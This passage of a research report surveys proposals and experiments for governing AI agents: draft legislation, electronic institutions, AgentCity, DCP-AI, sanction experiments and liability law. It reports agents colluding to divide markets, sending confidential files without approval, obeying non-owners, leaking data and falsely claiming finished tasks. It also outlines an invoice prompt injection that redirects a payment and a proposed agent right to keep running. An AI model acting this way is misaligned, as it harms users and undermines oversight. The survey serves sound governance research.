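The draft also sets duties that no contract or user consent could waive. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, use the user's data for advertising, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to keep real-time records of its actions. It could pass authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission, and the second agent would owe the same duties. The permission requirement is stricter than attenuation, which doesn't require the user's consent.

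The registration check is less strict. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a registry of "trusted AI agents", but the draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and gives the FTC or an approved certification body up to 180 days to evaluate it. A certification body could not earn most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, though it could earn all of it from providers as a group.

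The June draft's technical prerequisites were not yet in place, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*. The draft would give NIST 180 days to identify open protocols, or to publish model standards if none existed. These would include credentials that limit what an agent may do, checks on its identity and registration, records for auditors, and real-time notice that a user has withdrawn permission, which AP2 lacks. The standards could make an agent's authority easier to prove, but the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of the shop and the payment service, as Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*.

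The bill would create an enforceable duty of loyalty to the user, which is one of the things Wagman asks for, but not the liability rules that she thinks companies are unlikely to write for themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine finds nothing in the bill on when an agent can legally bind its user, or on how to divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. Even if the agent were registered and its records were complete, the bill would not determine who pays the difference.

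## How proposed agent institutions assign roles and authority

None of the protocols that Kang and Diponegoro scored fully defines roles, which are positions such as buyer, auditor or judge that carry the same permissions and duties whoever fills them. Two decades ago, researchers on multi-agent systems were designing software that defined such roles. They called it an electronic institution and used a fish market as one of their main examples.

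### A role as a set of permitted messages

Agents in an electronic institution act only by sending messages. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) therefore defines a role by "what can be said and to whom". It divides an institution into scenes, which in an auction house include registration, the auction and payment. Each scene has a protocol that states which role may send which message, and when. An agent that hasn't registered as a buyer can't enter the auction. In a rising-price auction, the software rejects any bid that doesn't beat the last one. When a buyer wins, the software deducts the price from the buyer's credit.

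A new agent is a "guest" until the institution has checked its credentials for the role it wants. Designers can also define relationships between roles, such as letting a committee's chair do whatever an ordinary member does, but not letting a member act as chair. None of this requires knowing how an agent makes its decisions, which is useful when strangers build the agents.

*Institutional AI* (2026) builds on this research and proposes "governance graphs" for today's agents. It describes two of the older tools: ISLANDER, for specifying roles and rules, and AMELI, for enforcing them while agents interact.

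*Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega, 2006) describes MASFIT, a system that let software agents bid in fish auctions at several Spanish ports at once. Buyers could use any agent, however it worked, after signing a contract and giving financial guarantees. The market then attached a "governor" to the agent, a program that intercepted every message to and from the agent and passed on only those the rules allowed at that moment. The agent chose how to bid but could not break the auction's rules, which makes MASFIT an example of regimentation.

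The market's authority came from contracts rather than from the governor. One contract bound the technology supplier and the fish markets, and another bound the markets and their buyers. The market owed the seller for every box it sold, so if a buyer defaulted, the market drew on a credit line the buyer had set up in advance. Noriega also points out an awkward overlap, since the company that supplied the technology for enforcing the rules could also supply buyers with ready-made bidding agents.

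Compranet, the Mexican government's purchasing system, got its authority from a statute that required federal bodies to use it. Its rules left more room for interpretation than MASFIT's, so the software couldn't prevent every violation. The Comptroller's Office resolved disagreements about the rules and could impose penalties.

### Ostrom's position, boundary and choice rules

Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, describes such arrangements more generally by sorting an institution's rules into seven types. Among these, position rules establish which positions exist and how many people hold each, boundary rules govern how people enter and leave those positions, and choice rules state what someone in a position may do. In MASFIT, "buyer" was a position, the financial guarantee was part of a boundary rule, and the governor enforced the choice rules.

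The other four types cover what information people share, which outcomes they can affect, how their decisions combine into one, and who receives benefits or bears costs. The credit line belongs to the last type because it determined who paid when a buyer defaulted.

Ostrom's team found 27 different boundary rules and 112 different choice rules in studies of shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. Ostrom had hoped to identify which rules led to success, but she gave up because they varied so much from place to place. The long-lasting systems instead shared more general principles. For example, most of the people affected by the rules could help change them, penalties started low and rose for repeat offenders, and disputes could be settled quickly and cheaply. A later review of more than 100 studies that tested these principles found that two-thirds supported them.

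This is a reason to doubt that one detailed set of rules would suit both a clothes shop's agents and a hospital's. Ostrom's principles may not fully apply to agents either. A fisher who breaks the rules has to face the same neighbours next season, but the operator of an agent that breaks them can replace it with a fresh copy.

### Sixteen institutions for an agent society

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, starts from a theory of society instead of from cases that lasted. The sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that every viable society must serve four functions:

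- adaptation, which means obtaining and using resources;
- goal attainment, which means choosing common goals and pursuing them;
- integration, which means holding the members together and managing their conflicts;
- latency, which means preserving the society's values over time.

Parsons then divided each function into the same four parts, since an economy, for example, also needs its own resources, goals, coordination and values. That makes sixteen cells, and Ruan assigns an institution for agents to each. These include courts that hear appeals, a constitution that software can read, and an institution that prepares new agents before they join. This preparation falls under "kinship and socialization" in Parsons' scheme because families do it for children.

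The functions also form a hierarchy in which values constrain the community's norms, norms constrain political rules, and political rules constrain economic activity. Ruan compares this to a thermostat, which uses almost no energy but controls a furnace that uses a lot. For example, if a society of agents held that people must be able to correct serious mistakes, its rules might require a day's delay on large transfers. No agent could then sell instant large transfers, however much customers would pay.

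### The OpenClaw audit

Ruan used the sixteen cells to audit OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and more than fifty projects around it. These projects include ClawHub, where people publish add-on skills for agents, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, which Meta bought in March 2026.

The audit asks four yes-or-no questions about each cell, 64 in all. Does it have the infrastructure it needs? Does anything actually operate? Does it coordinate with other cells? Do written values or principles guide it? A "yes" required public evidence of something built for governance and put to use. This table gives each cell's score out of four:

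| Function | Resources | Action | Coordination | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Investment: 1 | Production and quality control: 2 | Innovation: 1 | Commitment to shared standards: 1 |
| Goal attainment | Funding for governing bodies: 0 | Carrying out policy: 2 | Lawmaking: 1 | Constitution: 0 |
| Integration | Hearing competing interests: 0 | Membership and enforcement: 2 | Courts: 0 | Identity and entry criteria: 1 |
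| Latency | Certification: 0 | Preparing new agents: 0 | Moral community: 1 | Core values: 0 |

The total is 12 out of 64, or 19%. Nine of the twelve are for infrastructure and three are for working mechanisms. No cell scored for coordination or written principles.

Enforcement scored two and courts scored zero, which Ruan likens to a city with police but no courts. Enforcement scored two because ClawHub scans skills for malware and can hide suspicious ones. It began scanning after an attack that involved 1,184 malicious skills. But when an unsecured Moltbook database exposed 1.5 million agent access tokens, those affected had no process for seeking a remedy.

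A second test looked at exchanges between the four functions. Each function should supply something to each of the other three, which makes twelve paths. For instance, the economy should fund governing bodies, and those bodies should regulate the economy. None of the twelve paths worked, though three were partly formed. OpenClaw's agents had several ways to pay each other, but none of the payments went to a body that governed them.

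### What the audit measures

Ruan's coverage figure of "at most 19%" is better read as a middle estimate. Ruan presents it as a maximum because the scoring was generous, but the paper's sensitivity check gives 17% under strict scoring and 30% under generous scoring. Elsewhere, the paper calls the score a lower bound, because public evidence can miss internal mechanisms. Lawmaking also scores zero in the paper's worked example but one in its results table.

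The zero for exchange paths is also questionable. Ruan says one of the surveyed projects, Virtuals Protocol, has a governance design that connects the economy, politics and the community. Virtuals Protocol may not have counted because it belongs to the wider ecosystem rather than OpenClaw's core. The finding also largely repeats the zero for coordination, since cells that don't coordinate with each other can't exchange anything.

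Two researchers scored the 64 questions separately and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that they applied the criteria consistently. The audit didn't compare scores with fraud, accidents or any other harm, so it doesn't show that a higher score makes agents safer. A small online shop with no "moral community", for example, might still be safe for agents to use.

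Ruan accepts much of this, describing the use of Parsons as a way of organising the subject, not a claim that evidence could refute, and the full set of sixteen institutions as a recommendation. Ruan also concedes that agents may work around the institutions, that whoever defines a "working" institution could use that power to take control of the system, and that building only some of the institutions could do harm. For example, membership rules without courts would let a platform expel an agent with no appeal.

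Ruan looked at x402, MCP, A2A, ERC-8004 and other tools from separate teams, and found plenty of support for payments, some for identity, and almost none for appeals or for monitoring agents' values. Kang and Diponegoro found similar gaps using a different checklist. Ruan's explanation is that a team can earn money from a payment system but not from a constitution, which fits Chan's argument that companies have weaker incentives to address risks they share.

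### Separating the powers

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, an earlier working paper by the same author, applies institutional design to a single job. To keep one agent from planning a job, carrying it out and then judging its own work, the paper divides these powers among three branches. Legislation sets the job's terms, execution does the work within them, and adjudication checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step.

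The follow-up, *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), gives more detail about who fills each branch. In its design, agents legislate, software executes and humans adjudicate. Ruan and Zhang reason that nobody can reliably read an agent's thinking, but anyone can read the rules it helped to write if those rules are code on a public blockchain.

The working paper illustrates its design with a financial settlement across borders. A simpler case is a Spanish importer that owes a Japanese supplier €50,000. Under AgentCity's procedures, the payment would go roughly like this:

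1. An agent proposes terms, including the payee, the amount, the deadline and the compliance checks. It needs at least five sponsors. The agents debate the proposal and rank the options, and the vote counts only if 60% of them take part.
2. Software checks the terms against a constitution that humans wrote. A clerk agent enters them into a template for a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), and software confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved.
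3. Agents bid for the work. By default, the software gives 60% of the weight to quality, based on reputation and skills, and 40% to price.
4. The winning agent prepares the payment and files a cryptographic commitment to its records, so that it can't rewrite them later. Software compares its behaviour with its usual pattern and freezes the job if something looks wrong.
5. If the result passes the checks, the payment goes through and the agent's reputation score changes. If someone contests it, people decide.

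Requiring five sponsors and a vote is far too much for a routine invoice, but it makes more sense for a large project whose participants have different owners and no common boss.

### Who appoints each body and who can overrule it

| Body | Who fills it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | People who put up the capital and set the system's purpose | Humans, acting through the adjudication branch, can amend the founding rules |
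| Legislature | Agents whose owners have registered them and paid a deposit | Software rejects unconstitutional terms |
| Clerks | Four kinds of agent that the system supplies at the start | Written limits on their powers, and the Override Panel |
| Executors | Agents that win the bidding | Software can freeze their work, and the Override Panel can penalise their owners |
| Override Panel | Human adjudicators who have paid a deposit | A two-thirds majority can take a member's deposit |

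Agents decide what work gets done but not how the system evaluates them. For example, they can't change the formula for their own reputation scores. An agent's owner bears the penalties and can lose the deposit.

The Override Panel has the most power. It can freeze and unfreeze work, order penalties and amend the constitution. The people who judge a case can therefore also change the rules they judge it by, which is odd in a design based on the separation of powers. Ruan and Zhang place four limits on the panel. It needs a quorum of at least five, no member may be the sole approver of more than two similar decisions in a row, members connected to a participating agent must stand aside, and a two-thirds majority can penalise a member. None of these limits determines who chooses the members.

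Deposits are also supposed to make the adjudicators too expensive to bribe. Each of seven adjudicators deposits a seventh of the job's value, and a briber would have to cover at least five deposits, or about €35,700 for the €50,000 payment. A thief who could divert the whole payment would still gain about €14,300, although Ruan and Zhang call bribery at such prices "economically irrational".

Their condition for deterring a single dishonest agent has a similar form:

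*P* × *s* × *r* > *δ* × *V*

*P* is the chance of detection, *s* is the agent's deposit, *r* is the share of the deposit its owner would lose, *V* is the job's value and *δ* is the fraction the agent could steal. Suppose the agent in the example has a €5,000 deposit, all of which its owner would lose, and an 80% chance of being caught. The expected penalty is €4,000, which would deter thefts of less than 8% of the €50,000 payment. Deterring theft of the whole payment would take a deposit of more than €62,500, and few owners would lock up that much to earn a fee on one transfer.

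Because each agent has one vote, whatever its reputation or deposit, an owner who registers 100 copies of an agent gets 100 votes. The deposits make this expensive, and software checks for agents that vote alike, but Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that a group could stay below the level that triggers an alert.

Under the default settings, the treasury would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700. Humans with authority over the constitution would have to change the settings to close the gap.

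### When one model fills every role

Separate branches are useful only if they make different mistakes. Suppose hidden text in the supplier's invoice gives a thief's account number. The agents writing the terms read the invoice and name the thief's account as the payee. The executing agent then pays that account, as the terms require. Because the payment matches the terms, a check that compares the two will pass, and the case may never reach a human.

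If every agent runs on the same model, text that fools one will probably fool the rest, so a vote among 200 agents adds little protection. Ruan and Zhang suggest using models from several providers, but say their design can't guarantee that those providers are trustworthy. Different models may also fall for the same trick. Here it would be safer for the adjudicators to check the account number against a source other than the invoice, such as the importer's records of earlier payments.

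Ruan and Zhang have planned an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents, 15% of them adversarial. It will provide little evidence about shared weaknesses, because most runs will use a single model, which they had not chosen when they published the plan. It will also simulate the human adjudicators, so it can't test whether real people would notice a problem in time.

### Why anyone would accept the ruling

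In the working paper, disputes go to a "Judicial DAO" (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group that makes its decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain. If the DAO ruled against the Japanese supplier, the supplier could ask why the ruling should bind it. The paper acknowledges that it needs more theory on when everyone involved would accept such a body's decisions as legitimate.

MASFIT answered this question through contracts in which its buyers accepted the market's rules. The importer and the supplier could likewise sign a contract naming the DAO as their arbitrator, and a court might then enforce the DAO's decision. But the DAO's authority would come from the contract and the court, not from the blockchain. Similarly, the paper describes agents as "legally identifiable business entities", but only the law can give them that status.

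Ruan and Zhang belong to the NetX Foundation, and their working paper's design runs on NetX's own blockchain and token. They concede that a single company could in principle govern its agents with conventional software, and that a blockchain is necessary only among strangers on the open internet. Their design still uses one at every level, partly so that a company won't have to move its system when it starts working with outsiders.

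### Digital citizenship

Naranjo Emparanza (2026), in *Agents Don't Need a Better Brain — They Need a World*, proposes DCP-AI, an alternative with a much simpler system for making laws. Each agent has a "Citizenship Bundle", a signed file that links it to a responsible person or organisation and records its abilities, limits and past behaviour. The agent presents this file when it enters a new system. The system checks the agent's identity, intentions and history, then applies its own rules to decide whether to admit the agent.

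DCP-AI lets each shop or bank decide which agents to accept, whereas AgentCity has participants write common rules. This makes DCP-AI easier to adopt, because a company can begin with identity checks and records without joining a legislature. Amazon could still turn away an agent with a spotless record, however. For disputes between agents, DCP-AI provides for negotiation, then mediation, then arbitration, with past decisions serving as precedents. An arbitrator, like the Judicial DAO, would still need a source of authority.

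The plan has nine specifications. The four on identity, declared intentions, records and communication are final, but those on disputes, rights and representation are still at the "vision" stage. Naranjo Emparanza acknowledges that no deployment or comparative test has yet shown that the system works.

DCP-AI also gives agents four rights: a lasting identity, a transparent process, representation, and continued operation within set limits. These rights are meant to prevent arbitrary decisions, such as a platform deleting an agent's identity without explanation, which would also hurt the person relying on that agent. Naranjo Emparanza doesn't base them on any claim that agents are conscious. The right to continued operation is harder to justify when the agent's own principal wants to stop it. Someone whose shopping agent has started buying the wrong things should be able to switch it off at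 once, without following a procedure.

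## Experiments on agents under institutional rules

Neither AgentCity nor DCP-AI has results from a comparative test yet, but researchers have tried simpler institutions on small groups of agents. They usually give the same agents the same task under different rules and compare the outcomes.

### Governance graphs

*Institutional AI* proposes writing an institution as a governance graph that software can run. The graph is a public set of possible states for an agent, such as active or suspended, with arrows for the permitted moves between them. Each arrow specifies the evidence that triggers the move and can also set a penalty, a duration and a waiting period before the same move can happen again. One program, the Oracle, checks public records for the evidence. Another, the Controller, moves the agent and applies any penalty. As in the older electronic institutions, neither program needs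 access to the agent's internal workings.

The paper uses Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's distinction between norms and rules. A norm states who must do what, and when, while a rule also states the sanction for not complying, which they call the "or else". An instruction in an agent's prompt is usually only a norm, and the graph adds the sanction.

The simplest graph has two states, active and suspended, and about three settings. Under it, a small pricing oddity gets the same penalty as a cartel. Adding a warning state and a fined state makes the response more proportionate, but the designer then has to choose at least 18 settings.

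The companion experiment, also titled *Institutional AI*, uses those four states plus a brief fifth one for agents on their way back to good standing. Its agents run two firms that both sell products A and B, and the main offence is dividing the market between them. Firm 1 might move through the graph like this:

1. Firm 1 starts in Active and sells both products.
2. It stops making B, and its rival stops making A. The Oracle finds that each product now has one dominant seller and opens a case. The Controller moves Firm 1 to Warning, which costs nothing but appears in the notices that both firms receive.
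3. Firm 1 still sells only A. The Controller moves it to Fined and takes 35% of its profit for the round. The rate rises to 75% and then 100% if the firm persists, and no fine is below $200.
4. Firm 1 starts making B again. Two rounds of improvement earn it a credit, which it spends to reduce its fine. It passes through Credited and returns to Active.

If Firm 1 had kept selling only A, the Controller could have moved it to the Suspended state and set its production to zero for several rounds.

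### Why the firms would collude

In a Cournot market, named after a nineteenth-century economist, firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Here the price of each product is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the number of units that both firms make. Firm 1 can make A for $40 and B for $50, and Firm 2's costs are the other way round. The formula gives these results for one round:

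| What the firms do | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | Each makes about 47 of its cheaper product and 27 of the other | $63 for both | $1,444 each |
| Divide the market | Each makes 60 of its cheaper product only | $70 for both | $1,800 each |
| Divide, but Firm 1 cheats | Firm 1 makes 60 of A and 20 of B, Firm 2 makes 60 of B | $70 for A, $60 for B | $2,000 for Firm 1, $1,200 for Firm 2 |

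The first row is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output. If the firms divide the market, each earns $356 more because customers pay higher prices. Either firm could gain another $200 by cheating, so the arrangement lasts only while neither does. Lin and colleagues, whose setting the experiment reuses, found in 2024 that language models divided such markets without being told to collude or exchanging messages.

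As with AgentCity's deposits, a fine should deter collusion if its size, multiplied by the chance of paying it, is at least as large as the gain. At the 35% rate, a firm earning $1,800 would lose $630, which outweighs a $356 gain only if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. At the 75% rate, a 26% chance is enough.

### What happened in the Cournot experiment

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a fixed notice that prohibited collusion and market division and warned of possible monitoring. In the third, the governance graph was in force, and each firm received a notice every round with its status, penalties and how to recover.

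The collusion score runs from 0 to 4. It measures how far the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product in one firm exceed the competitive level. A complete division like the one in the table above scores 4.

| Measure | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
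| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Monitoring and sanctions lowered the mean score for all six pairs. The written notice had little effect overall, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more when the notice was present (3.60, against 2.93 without it).

The sanctions didn't make the firms obey from the start. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it punished at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It refused another 244 suspensions because the apparent coordination had not lasted long enough.

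The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the score measures the same two things that the Oracle punishes. The notices also included advice to "diversify across commodities", so a firm could improve its score by diversifying, without competing much harder on price. Profits fell, but partly because of the fines, so the drop doesn't show how much customers gained.

The comparison with the written notice is also uneven. That notice told firms to maximise their own profit, which made collusion attractive, and nothing happened to firms that ignored it. The third group received fines, but also personal updates and advice every round. A fourth group with the same updates and no fines would have helped separate the effects.

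The researchers wrote the rules, ran both the Oracle and the Controller, and chose the penalties after trial runs in the same market, though they fixed the penalties before the reported runs. They didn't need to separate these powers, because nobody could challenge a fine. A competition authority has to gather evidence, prove its case and collect the money from a company that can appeal. The experiment has no equivalent of these steps, so it can't show whether a governance graph would work better or worse than a court or regulator.

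The fines were also simulated. They reduced a profit figure that the model was prompted to maximise, whereas a real fine would have to be collected from the agent's owner.

### A written rule that worked

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that a written rule can be enough. In the experiment, an agent working for one organisation, Alpha, holds a confidential file and needs a specialist. It can use one inside Alpha or a better one at another organisation, Beta, but it may not send the file to Beta without approval or an authorised clean-up. Four models played 384 episodes under each set of rules.

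| Rules | Violations in 384 episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Software check based on the original permission | 0 |

With the detailed rule, the agents never tried to send the file improperly. With the software check, they tried in 51 episodes. The check stopped them every time, and they went on to finish the job properly in 44 of those episodes. A second software check, which relied on a less dependable record of the permission, let 22 violations through, so a check outside the agent is not always safer than a good instruction.

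In Abdullah X's test, agents gave up little by obeying, since sending the file with approval earned 9 points and sending it without approval earned 10. The detailed rule also described the forbidden act and the permitted alternatives. In the Cournot example, a firm that competes loses a fifth of its profit, and the agent has to recognise a profitable production plan as market division. These differences may explain why the written rule worked in one experiment and not the other, but no experiment has varied these factors within a single task.

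Abdullah X wrote the rules and built the environment that judged violations. Even with no violations recorded in 384 episodes, the true rate could be close to 1%.

### Running out of a shared resource

Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, use the term "artificial commons" for resources that agents share, such as computing power, databases and open-source code. They argue that agents that behave well individually can still exhaust such a resource together, so researchers should test models inside institutions, not only one at a time. They focus on sanctions and say that more punishment is not enough, because sanctions also have to be understandable, proportionate and reversible.

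For example, suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 fish, and the fish left after each round double, up to 100. Each agent can catch ten per round forever, because the 50 left become 100 again. If each catches 12, only two more than its sustainable share, the lake holds 80 fish in the second round and 40 in the third, when the agents catch them all.

GovSim (2024), the best-known early test, had language models manage a shared fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. Few models sustained the resource, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

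In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents in such a fishery make their own laws. After each round's catch, the five agents discuss the rules and may propose laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposed law, and the agents vote on it. If the law passes, the software applies it in every later round. A law can limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member. Each agent needs seven fish a round, and any agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings leaves the game for good.

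Rehm tested eight models with and without lawmaking at three levels of supply, running each model five times per condition. The table gives the share of the 40 runs in each condition that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Supply of fish | Without lawmaking | With lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful: 50 a round, 35 needed | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falling, with just enough overall | 5.0% | 5.0% |
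| Falling to 28 a round, 35 needed | 0% | 2.5% |

Lawmaking seems to help when there are enough fish, but even this result is statistically significant only before correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (*p* = 0.035 before, *p* = 0.211 after).

When the lake could feed only four agents, the group needed another source of food or fewer members. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but when the preview of a law named the agent to be expelled, the law passed only 1.6% of the time. Rehm then put versions of one removal law to repeated votes. The law passed 8% of the time when it named an agent to leave immediately, and 55% of the time when it postponed the removal until a later crisis.

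A shared reserve of 100 units raised survival in the worst case from 2.5% to 27.5%. Giving the models more time to reason also raised it to 27.5%, but all 11 successful groups with extra reasoning had removed members, while ten of the 11 with a reserve kept all five members. Both outcomes count as survival because the measure is only whether anyone starved.

This experiment gives agents more say than the Cournot experiment, but Rehm still chose the voting system and which parts of the world a law could change. The software also applied every law perfectly, so no one had to detect violations.

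### Who bears the loss

A group can also fail because of the rule that decides who is penalized for a shared failure. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had three agents contribute to a common target from their own resources. If they missed it, a rule determined which agent, if any, to eliminate. Elimination stood in for penalties such as throttling or shutdown. Chen kept the agents and the task the same and changed only this rule, in 33,924 games across seven models.

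If the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10, the two richer agents can reach it together. But if the rule eliminates the poorest agent after a failed round, they can contribute nothing at first, so that the round fails and the poorest agent is eliminated. Depending on the model, a poorest agent was eliminated in 30% to 87% of all games played under this rule.

Depending on the model, the average share of agents eliminated was 22 to 58 percentage points higher under the worst rule than under the best. The best rule also varied by model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four other models. An institution tested on one model may therefore need to be tested again when the model changes.

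The prompt's wording also affected outcomes. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the prompt said that the poorest would bear the loss, and 22% of the time when it didn't, although the payoffs were identical. Without that statement, the rate rose to 65% over three rounds, as agents worked out the rule from who had already been eliminated.

Abdullah X ran a milder test in which four agents shared 100 units of computing power and no agent could receive credit for a request above 30. Showing agents the cap made slightly more of them ask for exactly 30 when they needed less. Among agents told to maximise the group's welfare, such requests rose from 2 to 16 out of 256. Adding a sentence that told them to request only what they needed reduced the number to zero.

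These games are deliberately simple. Chen's agents can't talk to each other, and Abdullah X's sharing game lasts one round. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for a larger programme to compare institutions systematically, perhaps starting with agents that do scientific research together. It adds that humans must keep legitimate authority over the agents' goals and which risks are acceptable.

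### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) uses its archive to measure whether agents specialise, spread information and solve tasks together. Ruan cites an earlier version of the study, in which attempts at cooperative tasks succeeded 6.7% of the time. More than 770,000 agents had registered, but only about 90,700 were active during the study.

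Ruan describes this coordination as modest but statistically detectable. This result doesn't show that weak institutions caused the low success rate, because there was no comparison version of Moltbook with courts and enforceable rules. The success rate could also have been low because the tasks were hard or the agents had little reason to finish them.

Informal pressure seems weak there too. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that other researchers found posts with actionable instructions were more likely to attract replies warning against unsafe behaviour. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents mostly ignored community feedback and that no lasting leaders emerged. If both findings hold, such warnings probably have little effect.

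It is also unclear how much of Moltbook's activity comes from agents acting alone. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous posts from human-prompted ones, since agents running on their own post at regular intervals and human prompting disrupts that pattern. Li found that people had driven most of the episodes that made Moltbook famous, including the agents' supposed religions and declarations of hostility to humanity.

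### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed six agents more closely. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had email accounts, a chat server and persistent memory, and they could run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes trying to make them fail.

Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. Other people could send it messages but had no administrative authority over it. The agents didn't reliably respect this distinction. Some followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, some disclosed sensitive information, and the tests exposed vulnerabilities to impersonation. Agents also sometimes reported finishing a task when they had not. But they refused some improper requests, including one for help forging emails.

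A display name on a chat server does not prove the sender's authority. The agents could also edit their own instruction files, so if an owner had written "take orders only from me" in one, the agent could have changed it.

Shapira and colleagues present eleven selected cases, which show that these failures can happen but not how often. The software was buggy during part of the study, and the study had no comparison group with stricter rules. Signed messages would have made it harder to impersonate an owner. But the owner would still have had to decide what other people could ask the agent to do, since an agent that answers email has to respond to some requests from strangers.

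## Who is liable when an agent causes a loss

Every agent in *Agents of Chaos* had a named owner, but knowing the owner doesn't establish who is liable when an agent makes an expensive mistake. Liability is the legal duty to bear or compensate a loss.

Wagman's $5,000 family holiday is a hard case because only the agent's choices were wrong, while the payments and deliveries worked as they should. The agent booked the wrong weekend and accepted a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removed the checked bags. Suppose the nonrefundable flights cost $2,000 and the family can't use them.

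Each of the five parties that Wagman thinks might bear the loss has an obvious reply:

| Party | Why it might pay | What it could reply |
|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction was ambiguous | The dates were clear |
| Agent's provider | Its model misread the instruction | The user could have checked the booking |
| Airline | Its agent got worse terms for the customer | It supplied the tickets that the agent ordered |
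| Platform that ranked the options | It put a bad option near the top | The agent made the choice |
| Payment company | It carried out the payment | The user had authorised the agent to pay |

### What card and consumer rules cover

Card rules mostly protect people from payments they didn't authorise and from merchants that don't deliver. US federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but this user gave the agent a budget and a means to pay. A cardholder can also dispute a charge for something the merchant didn't supply as agreed, but the airline supplied what the agent ordered. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet preserve these protections and leave delivery and returns to merchants. Wagman complains that the terms don't clearly establish who bears a loss caused by the agent's judgment.

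Under UK rules, too, it is unclear who bears the loss from an unauthorised transaction when a user has given an agent a budget, although payment companies generally bear such losses, according to Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*. The rules also require the customer's explicit consent to a payment, as Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026) explains. Approving a $5,000 budget may or may not count as consent to each payment from it.

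Cancellation rights might help if the user acts quickly. US airlines have long had to let customers who book directly, at least a week before departure, either cancel for free or hold the fare for 24 hours. A user who read the confirmation email that evening might get the $2,000 back without proving that anyone was at fault. European and British shoppers can usually cancel an online order within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

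The family may have a claim against the airline over the missing bags if the airline's agent misled the user's agent about them, even if the family has to accept the flights.

### The principal answers for the agent

Agency law applies when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal. A deal within the agent's authority binds the principal, so the user would owe the airline for the flights. This rule is fair to the airline, which couldn't see the user's conversation about dates. It also lets merchants accept agents' orders without investigating each one and gives users a reason to choose their agents carefully.

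If a human travel agent had made the mistake, the family would still owe the airline but could recover the money from the travel agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sets out the relevant duties using the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. An agent must interpret instructions reasonably, sometimes ask for clarification, and take the care that similar agents normally take.

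Software owes the family none of these duties, because under the Restatement an agent must be a person, an organisation or another entity that can have legal rights and obligations. If agency law were applied by analogy to the holiday, it would bind the user to the airline but leave the user with nobody to sue, unless a court or legislature put the provider in the agent's place.

Kolt also explains why the usual ways of managing agents work badly on software. Bonuses and fines rely on self-interest, but money doesn't motivate AI agents by default. Programming them to pursue it would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to control. And the problem is often competence, not motivation. The agent that booked the wrong weekend had no incentive to make that mistake. The user could watch every step, but would then lose much of the benefit of delegating.

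When an agent harms a stranger, the principal's liability under agency law traditionally depends on how much control the principal had. Kolt warns that operators could therefore reduce their liability by supervising their agents less. The Restatement does make principals liable for negligently selecting, training or supervising an agent, but only if the harm was foreseeable. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh raise the same concern about unforeseeable acts in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025).

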